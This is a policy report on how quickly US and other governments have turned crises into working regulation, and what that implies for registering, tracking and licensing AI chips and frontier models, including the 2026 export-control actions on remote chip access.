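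WVXU's *Rep. Emilia Sykes introduces new railway safety bill* (2026) noted in February that Congress had still passed no bill in response to the derailment three years earlier. The measure revived in May without a new disaster, when President Trump endorsed it and the House transportation committee added it to a $580 billion highway bill. The railroads objected that 2025 had been their safest year by several metrics, according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams "hypocrisy" as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*. Nehls, who had earlier refused the hearings, sponsored the amendment, according to *Rail Safety Bill Clears Key Hurdle* in The MAHA Report, an advocacy newsletter. Graves still opposed the measure.

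The rail provisions then stalled along with the highway bill. *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language* (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026) reports that in July Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs a Senate committee, leaned against adding the provisions to a temporary extension of the existing highway law. The full House never voted on the larger bill. The existing law expires on 11 December 2026, and Land Line expects another extension (*Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?*), which would leave the matter to the Congress that convenes in January. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the House committee, has said that it won't start from scratch, according to Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026). About 1,400 days after the derailment, the bill has not passed, but it still could.

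### What separates fast from slow

In this set, light measures did not pass faster than strict ones. The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 took 257 and 87 days, though they set up a form of licensing in which a company had to satisfy the FDA before it could sell a new drug. The law that followed Bhopal was the slowest of all, though it mostly made businesses disclose the chemicals they stored and released. The Bhopal gas leak killed thousands of people in India, but its distance from the United States doesn't fully explain the delay, because the EPA's *More on EPCRA* notes that a similar accident happened in West Virginia about six months later.

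Whether the main disputes had already been settled explains more about how quickly the laws passed. Ballentine writes that most of the disputes over the drug bill, which had spent years in Congress, had been resolved by 1937. The stricter accounting bill had cleared its committee before the WorldCom scandal. The oil bill had been drafted, but there was no agreement on state law, and Congress had to work out most of its financial reform from the beginning after Lehman's collapse. The weakness of this explanation is that it is easier to call a dispute settled once the law has passed.

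A frightened legislature can act quickly even when it is unprepared. The Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack* describes how the House and Senate disagreed about whether federal employees or contractors should screen airline passengers. They still produced a compromise in 69 days. Lehman's collapse also frightened Congress, which approved a $700 billion rescue fund 18 days later. Congress was responding to an emergency that was still getting worse, while new rules for banks could wait. A government facing an AI emergency might similarly find money or impose a ban within weeks but take years to pass a licensing law.

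Attaching a measure to a larger bill gets it past opponents who could block it as a separate bill, but the measure then has to wait for the larger bill to pass. The right-to-know law passed as part of a renewal of Superfund, and the aircraft law as part of a year-end spending package. Both are among the slow cases, and the rail provisions are now waiting on a larger bill too.

When a disaster falls within a Congress's two-year term probably matters too. Bills lapse at the end of each term, and seven of the nine laws passed in a Congress's second year. The four slowest responses all followed shocks in the last months of one Congress or the first three months of the next, when legislators had the most time ahead of them. The WorldCom and thalidomide stories, which led to faster laws, both broke in the summer of an election year. But Congress passes more laws in second years anyway, and the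 Deepwater Horizon disaster, which also happened in an election year, led to no safety law. Still, a law might well take longer to pass after a shock in early 2027 than after the same shock in mid-2028.

### Dodd-Frank after the signature

A law may contain few usable rules when it is signed. Dodd-Frank required regulators to write nearly 400, many with deadlines. The law firm Davis Polk tracked them in its *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2012), *Dodd-Frank Three-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2013), *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016) and a seventh-anniversary update (2017). The fourth-year figures come from Dodd Frank Update's *Dodd-Frank by the numbers*.

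| Years after signature | Final rules | Share of required rules | Passed deadlines without a final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 123 of 398 | 31% | 62% |
| 3 | 158 of 398 | 40% | 62% |
| 4 | 208 of 398 | 52% | 45% |
| 6 | 274 of 390 | 70% | 23% |
| 7 | 280 of 390 | 72% | not given |

Regulators took about four years to finish half the rules, roughly twice as long as the statute had taken. Progress then nearly stopped, with only six rules finished between the statute's sixth and seventh anniversaries. In 2017, regulators had yet to propose 80 rules. Davis Polk called it a period of "stasis". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did not complete its rule on recovering executives' bonuses after accounting errors until October 2022, more than twelve years after the statute was signed.

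The Hill's *More than half of Dodd-Frank rules still in the works* reported that regulators blamed the delays on the number and complexity of the issues, and on many rules depending on others. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because some agencies were much quicker. After four years the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives, had finished 50 of its 60 rules, while the SEC had finished 42 of 95. A minor definition and a major trading ban each count as one rule, so these figures don't measure how much of the reform was in place. They do show how much a legislature can leave undone when it hands the details to agencies. An AI licensing act that left the compute threshold, the application form and the safety tests to later rules would risk similar delays.

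## How long did past tracking, reporting and licensing schemes take to start working?

Dodd-Frank's rules mostly told banks what they could and could not do. A registry also needs a database that thousands of companies can use and staff to catch wrong entries. Five American schemes that track dangerous or valuable goods, or require companies to report incidents, give a better idea of how long it takes to set these up.

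The table lists the schemes by lag, counted from the president's signature to the date companies had to comply. This can understate how long a scheme took to start working, because companies may have to comply well before a registry works. For the two schemes not yet in force, the count stops at the end of November 2026.

| Scheme | Signed | Deadline in the law | Companies had to comply | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
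| Laboratories with dangerous pathogens | June 2002 | Interim rule by December 2002 | November 2003 | 1 year 5 months |
| High-risk radioactive sources | August 2005 | Rule by August 2006 | January 2009 | 3 years 5 months |
| Cyber incidents at critical infrastructure | March 2022 | Final rule by October 2025 | Not yet | 4 years 8 months so far |
| Medicine packages | November 2013 | Full tracing by November 2023 | May 2025 (manufacturers) to November 2027 (small pharmacies) | 11 years 6 months to 14 years |
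| Ammonium nitrate sales | December 2007 | Final rule by December 2008 | Not yet | 18 years 11 months so far |

Congress's deadlines were a poor guide to how long these schemes took. The scheme with a one-year deadline for its final rule still has none after almost nineteen years. Agencies suffered no obvious penalty for being late, which is a reason to be cautious about the deadlines in the Chip Security Act, a US measure on location verification.

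### Pathogens and radioactive sources

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act became law the following June. It required laboratories that held certain microbes and toxins to register with the government, and the people who handled them to pass a background check.

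Congress ordered an interim final rule within 180 days. The agencies published it in December 2002, a few days late, and phased in its requirements until November 2003. Background checks were behind schedule by then, so officials gave provisional certificates to laboratories that had submitted their paperwork. The register is still in use and covers a few hundred organisations.

After the September 11 attacks, officials worried that terrorists could build a "dirty bomb" from the radioactive sources that hospitals and factories use. The Energy Policy Act of August 2005 gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a year to write a tracking rule. The NRC (2006) published it in November 2006, three months late. Manufacturers had to give every source a unique serial number. Licensees had to report the sources they held and every later transfer or disposal, and check the records against their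 actual sources once a year.

The NRC then needed more than two years to start collecting the data. Another version of its rule set the first reports for June 2007, but the published rule set them for November 2007. Less than four weeks before the November date, the NRC (2007) moved it to 31 January 2009 and changed nothing else. The online database was still under development in April 2008, according to Government Executive's *NRC to expand radioactive materials tracking system* (2008). Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Deploys National Source Tracking System* (2009) reported that it was running by January 2009.

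The system began with about 1,350 licensees. In 2008 the NRC proposed adding another 3,500, who held 17,000 less dangerous sources. The NRC's page on the rule still lists only the two most dangerous categories, so this larger and more scattered group never joined.

### Ammonium nitrate

Ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, was the main explosive in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. In December 2005, a House subcommittee held a hearing on a bill to control its sale (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2005). Congress passed such a law in a spending act two years later, more than twelve years after the bombing.

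Under the law, buyers and sellers would register with the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which would check their names against the terrorist watchlist. Sellers would turn away anyone without a registration number. The law required a proposed rule within six months and a final rule within a year, and the ban on unregistered sales was to start six months after that.

DHS published its proposal in August 2011, more than three years late. Four years later it was still reviewing public comments, according to Medill National Security Zone's *Congress pushes for rules on explosive fertilizer* (2015). Some states had passed their own rules rather than wait, though experts worried that buyers would drive to a state without any.

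In July 2023, the ammonium nitrate rule was still at the proposal stage in the government's list of planned regulations (Federal Register, 2023). By September 2025, it had moved to "Long-Term Actions" in the *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (Federal Register, 2025), the heading for rules on which an agency expects to take no action for at least a year. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS now responsible, calls the scheme a "proposed regulatory program" on its page *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program*.

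### Medicines

The Drug Supply Chain Security Act aims to keep counterfeit and stolen medicines out of pharmacies. Each package carries a serial number, and every company that sells it passes the data on electronically, so investigators can trace a suspect package back to its maker. Congress passed the act in November 2013 together with rules for pharmacies that mix their own drugs, after contaminated injections from one such pharmacy caused a deadly meningitis outbreak. Tracing packages would not have prevented that outbreak, but the crisis helped an existing proposal pass, as Kingdon would expect.

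The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act (DSCSA) allowed ten years to put its drug-tracking rules in place. The FDA then added a one-year "stabilization period", which ended in November 2024, according to RAPS's *FDA grants small dispensers two-year delay for DSCSA tracking rules*. In June 2024 the FDA gave small pharmacies two more years. No other companies got more time then, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *FDA Grants Small Dispensers More Time but Nobody Else*, but the FDA later exempted eligible manufacturers until May 2025.

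In August 2026 the agency extended the small pharmacies' exemption again, to November 2027. ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief* stresses that the extension covers only some of the act's requirements. Most of the supply chain has had to comply since 2025, which leaves a gap at the last step before the patient. Medicine tracing is therefore much further along than the ammonium nitrate scheme, even though its lag for small pharmacies will reach fourteen years.

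### Cyber incidents

In May 2021 hackers forced the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, to shut down. That attack and the earlier SolarWinds espionage campaign led to the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). President Biden signed it ten months after the pipeline attack. The law will require companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

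The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022 gave CISA two years to propose a reporting rule and another 18 months to finish it (Wiley, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026). CISA published the proposal only weeks late, in April 2024, but missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. In July 2026 it was aiming for September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October. On 10 November the review was still pending, and only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) projects that the rule will take effect in early 2027, about five years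 after the act passed.

### Where the time went

**Defining what the scheme covers.** Farmers buy ammonium nitrate as fertiliser, mines use it in explosives, and drugstores sell it in cold packs. Congress left DHS to decide how much of it a product must contain to fall under the rule. The 2011 proposal set a minimum weight and percentage and exempted cold packs. After reading the comments, DHS decided it needed its own data and commissioned tests from Sandia National Laboratories in July 2012. DHS's *Notice of Availability of Redacted Ammonium Nitrate Security Program Technical Assessments Report* (2019) presented the results seven years later and asked the public whether the definition should change. The NRC did not have this problem because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already sorted radioactive sources into categories.

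CISA had to define which companies must report and which incidents they must report. According to Wiley, commenters said that the proposal covered too many companies and that its broad definition of an incident would flood the agency with trivial reports. They also said it overlapped with other federal reporting rules.

**Building the database.** The ammonium nitrate scheme would have required DHS to check each applicant within 72 hours and run a website and call centre where sellers could verify a buyer's number. When DHS first asked for advice, some respondents wanted everything online, while others said too few farmers had computers. The NRC's database was simpler and served far fewer users, but it still arrived more than a year after the published start date.

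Manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies each keep their own records for tracing medicines, rather than sharing a single database. Their systems have to exchange data on every package, so one unprepared company can hold up its trading partners. By contrast, a laboratory or radiation clinic only has to send its own report to the government.

DHS's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* (2011) estimated that between 64,950 and 106,200 farms and businesses bought ammonium nitrate and between 2,486 and 6,236 sold it. It put the programme's cost at $300 million to $1.04 billion over ten years, with more than half going to checks at the point of sale. DHS calculated that the rule would pay for itself if it prevented one attack like the Oklahoma City bombing every 14 years. That is a reasonable case for the country as a whole, but a farm shop would have to check every buyer's registration number and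 would see little of the benefit.

Small pharmacies have the same problem. They often lack the money and equipment to exchange package data, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *FDA Launches Small Dispenser Assessment, Grants DSCSA Exemptions* (2026). For the exemption, the FDA counts a pharmacy company as small if it has no more than 25 full-time pharmacists and technicians. The FDA began formally assessing these pharmacies' abilities only in 2026, and the latest extension of the exemption gives it time to finish, according to its page *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*. If it had done this assessment in 2014, it might have designed a simpler system for them.

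A registry that records only new items misses everything already in use. The NRC dealt with this by making licensees report all the radioactive sources they held at the start. The FDA let companies keep selling unmarked packages that had entered the supply chain before serial numbers became compulsory. That exemption works for medicines because they expire within a few years. It would work less well for AI chips, because old chips remain useful. If owners had to report their existing chips instead, smugglers would have good reason not to declare theirs.

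**Staff and money.** In 2007 DHS also launched a programme to inspect security at high-risk chemical plants. The specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2008) said the delay on ammonium nitrate was probably partly due to the same small staff putting the plants first. A gap in DHS funding in early 2026 forced CISA to cancel a month of public meetings on CIRCIA. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) warned that the final rule would probably be delayed.

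A scheme can also lose staff if it is delayed for long. Chemical Facility Security News' *Reader Comment* (2026) quotes a DHS budget document that proposed cutting chemical inspectors because of "the delay in implementing" the ammonium nitrate law and because the plant programme's legal authority had expired in 2023. CISA's active chemical-security staff fell from 214 to 52 in the year to September 2025, according to *Chemical Security*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. That probably leaves too few people to run a register of 100,000 fertiliser buyers.

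**Litigation.** The agencies publicly attributed these delays mostly to comments, tests, funding and unready companies, rather than to lawsuits, a common explanation for slow American regulation. The threat of a lawsuit may still have slowed them down. A court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection, so each objection adds work before the agency can issue the final rule. Companies that dislike a rule can therefore delay it for years by raising objections, without going to court.

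### What the quicker schemes had in common

The pathogen and radiation schemes both covered a short list of sites, and both had an experienced regulator that did not have to start by finding out who its registrants were. Since 1997, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had registered laboratories that shipped dangerous microbes, so the new law extended a system it already ran. The NRC and its state partners had licensed the owners of radioactive sources for decades and had collected a voluntary inventory from them before the rule.

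Neither an experienced regulator nor earlier voluntary reporting guaranteed speed. The FDA knew the drug industry well, but medicine tracing still took more than a decade. CISA had accepted voluntary incident reports for years, but CIRCIA has still not taken effect. The number of companies seems to have mattered more. Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules*, puts the number that CIRCIA would cover at about 316,000, compared with a few hundred laboratories. But five cases are too few to separate the effect of the number of companies from other differences between the schemes. CIRCIA will almost certainly take effect before the ammonium nitrate law, even though it covers more organisations.

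The interim final rule also helped the pathogen scheme, because laboratories had already been registering for two years when the agencies published the permanent version in 2005. DHS tried to settle the definition of ammonium nitrate before registering anyone, and it never completed either step.

### How closely AI chips fit

The number of AI chips is not a serious obstacle to tracking them. If each chip uses one and a half to two kilowatts, including its share of cooling, OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 would have powered about a million, whereas the medicine scheme deals with billions of packages. The number of owners is a bigger problem, but AI chips compare well with radioactive sources in this respect. Five companies owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, and a handful of designers could supply serial numbers for nearly all new chips.

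The lag for chips in large data centres might therefore be between 17 months, as for the pathogen scheme, and about three and a half years, as for the radiation scheme. A government could perhaps shorten this lag by using an interim final rule and accepting simple spreadsheets at first. But chips differ from radioactive sources in two important ways.

First, owners of strong radioactive sources already had licences, while a company inside the United States can buy AI chips without one. BIS knows the exporters but has no list of domestic owners to start from. Second, regulators can sort radioactive sources by physical danger, which is a stable measure, while a definition of an "advanced" chip goes out of date. Designers can also make chips that fall just below the threshold, as Nvidia did for China after the 2022 export controls. A registry could avoid some of this by covering every data-centre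 chip from the main designers, but it would then record many harmless ones.

The medicine and fertiliser schemes are relevant to the remaining 29% of compute, which belongs to smaller cloud companies, universities, firms abroad and many others. Some of the chips pass through resellers before reaching these owners. They would find a registry most burdensome, and smugglers are more likely to buy through a small reseller than from Microsoft. A registry that began with the biggest data centres would therefore be quick to build but would first record the chips least likely to go missing. The NRC's unfinished expansion suggests that smaller owners might never be added unless the original law set a date for including them.

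Reporting duties on AI developers would cover far fewer companies than CIRCIA, since only about a dozen firms train frontier models, but there would still be disputes over what counts as an incident. A narrow first rule, such as one covering only break-ins by AI agents to other companies' systems, could start sooner than a rule meant to cover every kind of harm.

The pathogen scheme is the closest of the five to licensing, because a laboratory may not hold the listed microbes without the government's approval. Officials could judge locks, storage and staff against established practice. No standard for a safe training run is as well established, so an AI licensing scheme would probably take longer than 17 months. Provisional certificates would let developers keep working while officials reviewed their applications, but a developer could then finish a risky training run before anyone had assessed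 it.

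## What can a government order within weeks under laws it already has?

Each of those five schemes began with a new statute. A government in a hurry can also use powers its legislature granted years earlier. In the United States, the strongest of these concern exports, and BIS can use them to bind a single company in a day and a whole industry within a week.

| Power | What it can do quickly | Where it stops |
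|---|---|---|
| Interim final rule on exports | Require licences for a type of chip, a country or a use | Someone must export something |
| "Is informed" letter | Require one company to get a licence at once | Same limit, and it binds only the recipient |
| Entity List | Cut a named foreign company off from American goods | Misses buyers nobody has identified |
| Information demand under the Defense Production Act | Make domestic companies answer questions | Stops nothing |
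| Emergency economic powers | Block dealings in which foreigners have an interest | The threat must come largely from abroad |

### Rules first, comments later

Most federal agencies must publish a proposal and consider comments before they can issue a binding rule, a step that the fertiliser scheme never got past. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the chip controls, exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from this procedure, so it can go straight to an interim final rule. BIS announced a package of chip controls on 17 October 2023, and most of them took effect a month later, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). Some duties in BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applied from 2 December, three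 days before the Federal Register printed the rule.

Drafting a rule can take far longer. In May 2025 BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme inherited from the Biden administration. BIS had no replacement ready, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out, and the new rule took eighteen months.

### Letters to a single company

An "is informed" letter is faster still. BIS privately tells a company that certain dealings carry an unacceptable risk, and from then on the company needs a licence for them, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. BIS restricted Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips company by company in April 2025, and told Nvidia that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future" (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025)). These restrictions can also end quickly. A letter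 that the chip-design software company Cadence received on 23 May 2025 lasted 40 days, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

The order that shut down Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable, in June 2026 was a letter of this kind. It arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred access by foreign nationals anywhere, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

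The Commerce Department lifted the controls after 18 days. By then Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and to inform it of any malicious activity (The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). An export letter issued under existing law had led to something close to a reporting duty for one company.

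The letter's legal basis was questionable. It cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners of every nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether prompting a model involves an export, since the user never sees the weights or source code. Three BIS opinions between 2009 and 2014 had treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026).

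Rozenshtein finds the government's case at least plausible, because a model's answers might be controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. The reply in the Harvard Law Review is that the letter targeted the models and did not mention particular answers. A customer sued on 23 June, eleven days after Anthropic complied. In the first weeks of a crisis, a legally doubtful order can work as well as a sound one if the company would rather comply than go to court.

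Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that letters often come before broader public restrictions. They are therefore a useful stopgap while officials draft a rule. But because the letters are secret, other companies have to guess what the government objects to.

### Blacklists, questions and sanctions

The Entity List names foreign companies and other bodies that exporters may not supply without a licence. BIS can add names with immediate effect, as it did with 13 Chinese entities on the day it announced the October 2023 package. It added more than 140 in December 2024, and for some of them the controls also cover certain goods made abroad with American technology (Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*).

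Listing a company suits a smuggling scandal in which the culprit is known, though officials still have to agree to do it. The US government has reportedly wanted to list Megaspeed, a company caught up in the recent Nvidia scandal, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The easiest existing power to use on domestic companies is the power to demand information. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on industrial supply, gives the president this power, and Biden's 2023 order used it to require reports on large training runs. A president could issue a similar order within days, and it would cover even companies that export nothing. But it would only give officials information, and they would need another power to stop a training run. Most of the act also expires unless Congress periodically renews it, so the power might have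 lapsed when a crisis occurs.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president declare an emergency over a foreign threat and then block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury already uses it to prohibit providing certain cloud services to Russia, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. But the act exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

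In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs. The ruling matters little for compute, because the president can still use the act to block transactions. In January President Trump had announced a 25% tariff on some advanced AI chips under a different trade law. That tariff exempts chips meant for the American technology supply chain, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), so it does not slow American developers.

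### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security made the fullest recent use of these powers in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which it released on 15 November. The measure took effect four days later, with comments open until 19 January 2027. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier.

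The BIS announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the government was split over issuing the rule.

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, even through a subsidiary abroad, but they could apparently rent them. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought many chips and sold computing time to China. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that they know will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to computing power for companies from Macau and the other countries under an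 American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran, and for any company whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places. BIS decides applications case by case.

The duty continues after delivery. Suppose a data centre operator in Japan buys chips for local customers and a year later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit. Under the rule, the change of use counts as a new transfer, so the operator itself must apply for a licence, even if it never dealt with the original exporter.

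Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift. The threat may still work, because a data centre that loses its supply of new chips will soon fall behind its competitors.

The only exemption is for computing power used solely to recommend products or content, as online shops and social media companies do. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS, and systems that generate new content don't qualify.

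### How many chips is the limit?

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. To calculate it, multiply the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on, and take the highest result. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

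12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA relays a similar estimate of about 750 H100s or H200s. A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security allows a rough check, since it gives the H200 as an example of a chip below 21,000 TPP. Even at 21,000 TPP each, it would take about 570 chips to reach the limit. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of around 36,000, so about 330 of them reach it.

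A cluster of 760 H100s is far too small to train a frontier model quickly. At 40% of its peak speed, it would do about 3 × 10^17 operations per second, so it would need just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. WilmerHale calls the limit notably low and says the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of linked data centres that share work as a single pool. A Chinese company could apparently avoid it by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips would have to work together, but it would be adequate for serving users or running many small experiments. BIS could respond by notifying individual companies by letter that they need a licence, which the rule allows.

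### New destinations and customer checks

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS considers chips sent to these countries unusually likely to reach forbidden buyers. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved entities.

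Recipients in the five countries with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports must identify the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS has in effect set up a small chip register without asking Congress, though it covers only some shipments to the five countries and relies on sellers' reports.

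The data-centre control applies when the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which could reward exporters for not asking. Under the rule, exporters must therefore find out how the data centre checks its own customers, and whether anyone from China or the other restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. They must also consider whom those customers are working for, because a Singaporean company that rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese one can also fall under the control.

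Suppose an American server maker has an order for 2,000 H100s from a data centre in Japan, and the data centre refuses to discuss its customers. Holland & Knight and WilmerHale read the rule as presuming that the server maker knows the chips are for a forbidden use, so it would have to apply for a licence or drop the sale. National Law Review calls the refusal only a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping. Under either reading, the server maker can't ship the chips despite the refusal and later claim it didn't know how they would be used.

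This arrangement helps explain how such a broad rule could start in four days. Exporters and data centres do most of the checking, at their own expense, and BIS mainly needs staff to decide applications and investigate suspicious sales. Two weeks after the rule took effect, there is little evidence of whether it works. A Chinese company that rents through two or three intermediaries may still get past an honest exporter.

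BIS also says some of these deals were already illegal, because a 2023 rule covered chips bought on behalf of a Chinese company or used mainly by one remotely. It wants violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deals contestable. BIS had earlier advised that supplying computing capacity was a service outside its rules. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to remote use. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. If a court decides that BIS needed that bill, it could strike down parts of the data-centre control. The licences for the five countries look safer because they concern physical shipments.

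### The gap at home

Suppose instead that an American company buys 100,000 chips from Nvidia, installs them in Texas and trains a model with 10^27 FLOP. The company has exported nothing, so the November rule doesn't apply. The data-centre control covers hardware sent abroad, so it appears not to apply even if a Chinese company rents time in the Texas data centre.

Export law gives officials some indirect leverage over the American developer. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, and model weights are the clearest example of technology that could be controlled this way. A letter covering the weights could keep them from employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, though Rozenshtein warns that this might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A letter can also cut off foreign customers, as the one to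 Anthropic did. Both restrictions would hurt the company, but a developer with enough American staff and customers could continue training.

Officials can also ask companies to act voluntarily. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, The Straits Times reported in June. The request put some pressure on OpenAI because it came soon after Anthropic's letter, but it concerned a finished model. The US government can therefore impose binding rules within days of a chip scandal. If an American model causes an accident, the government can demand information, restrict foreign access and bargain, but export law gives it no direct way to forbid the next training run.

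### Brussels and Beijing

The European Commission can act more directly against a model's developer. Under the AI Act it can demand documents, test a general-purpose model, and order the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These powers apply to American and European developers alike, but only if the model is offered in Europe. They would largely not cover a company in California that trained a model only for its own use there.

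Chinese regulators can give instructions to domestic companies even when no export is involved. In September 2025 the country's internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. American export law doesn't authorize an equivalent order to a domestic buyer. Chinese officials often don't publish such instructions, so outsiders have trouble telling how strictly they apply or when they end.

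## How does chip tracking work, and how soon could it be running?

The November rule relies on exporters and data centres to find out who uses their chips and to report it honestly. Chip tracking would let officials check part of that information. The simplest form is a list of who bought which chip, which a government could start within months. A more ambitious form is software that estimates a chip's location, and Nvidia already has a version. The most ambitious is a chip that won't start without a valid licence, which would take years to design and build.

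### How much smuggling is there?

Nobody has a reliable count of the chips smuggled into China. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports tracking, puts the total for 2024 at 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion. It gives no range for the number of chips and no method, but the figures imply a plausible price of $36,000 to $50,000 per chip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips reaching China in three months. As a rough check, that pace would come to $4 billion a year, a little below the Action Fund's figure, though the two may cover different periods.

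*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a much larger estimate from analysts who think more than a million deliberately weakened Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. But Nvidia designed some weakened chips for legal sale in China, so this total is not a count of smuggled banned chips and shouldn't be added to one.

Court cases and investigations give firmer evidence about individual smuggling networks, but they don't show how much is smuggled in total. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced restricted chips to China through universities and Southeast Asian ports, and examined the owners of a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips. That figure is not an estimate of how much the company smuggled. Reports can also be unclear about units. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security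 Act* describes an alleged plot to send China 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million, but at about $283,000 each, these were more likely servers that held several chips.

Nvidia argues that the known chip diversion is insignificant next to the computing power China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). That could be true, but Barnett estimated that training a dangerous model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, so 140,000 smuggled chips would be enough if someone could gather most of them in one place.

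### Lists and inspections

A sales register is the quickest form of tracking to start, because chip companies already hold most of the information it needs about each chip's first sale, such as the buyer and delivery address, and BIS now receives some of that information every month under the November rule.

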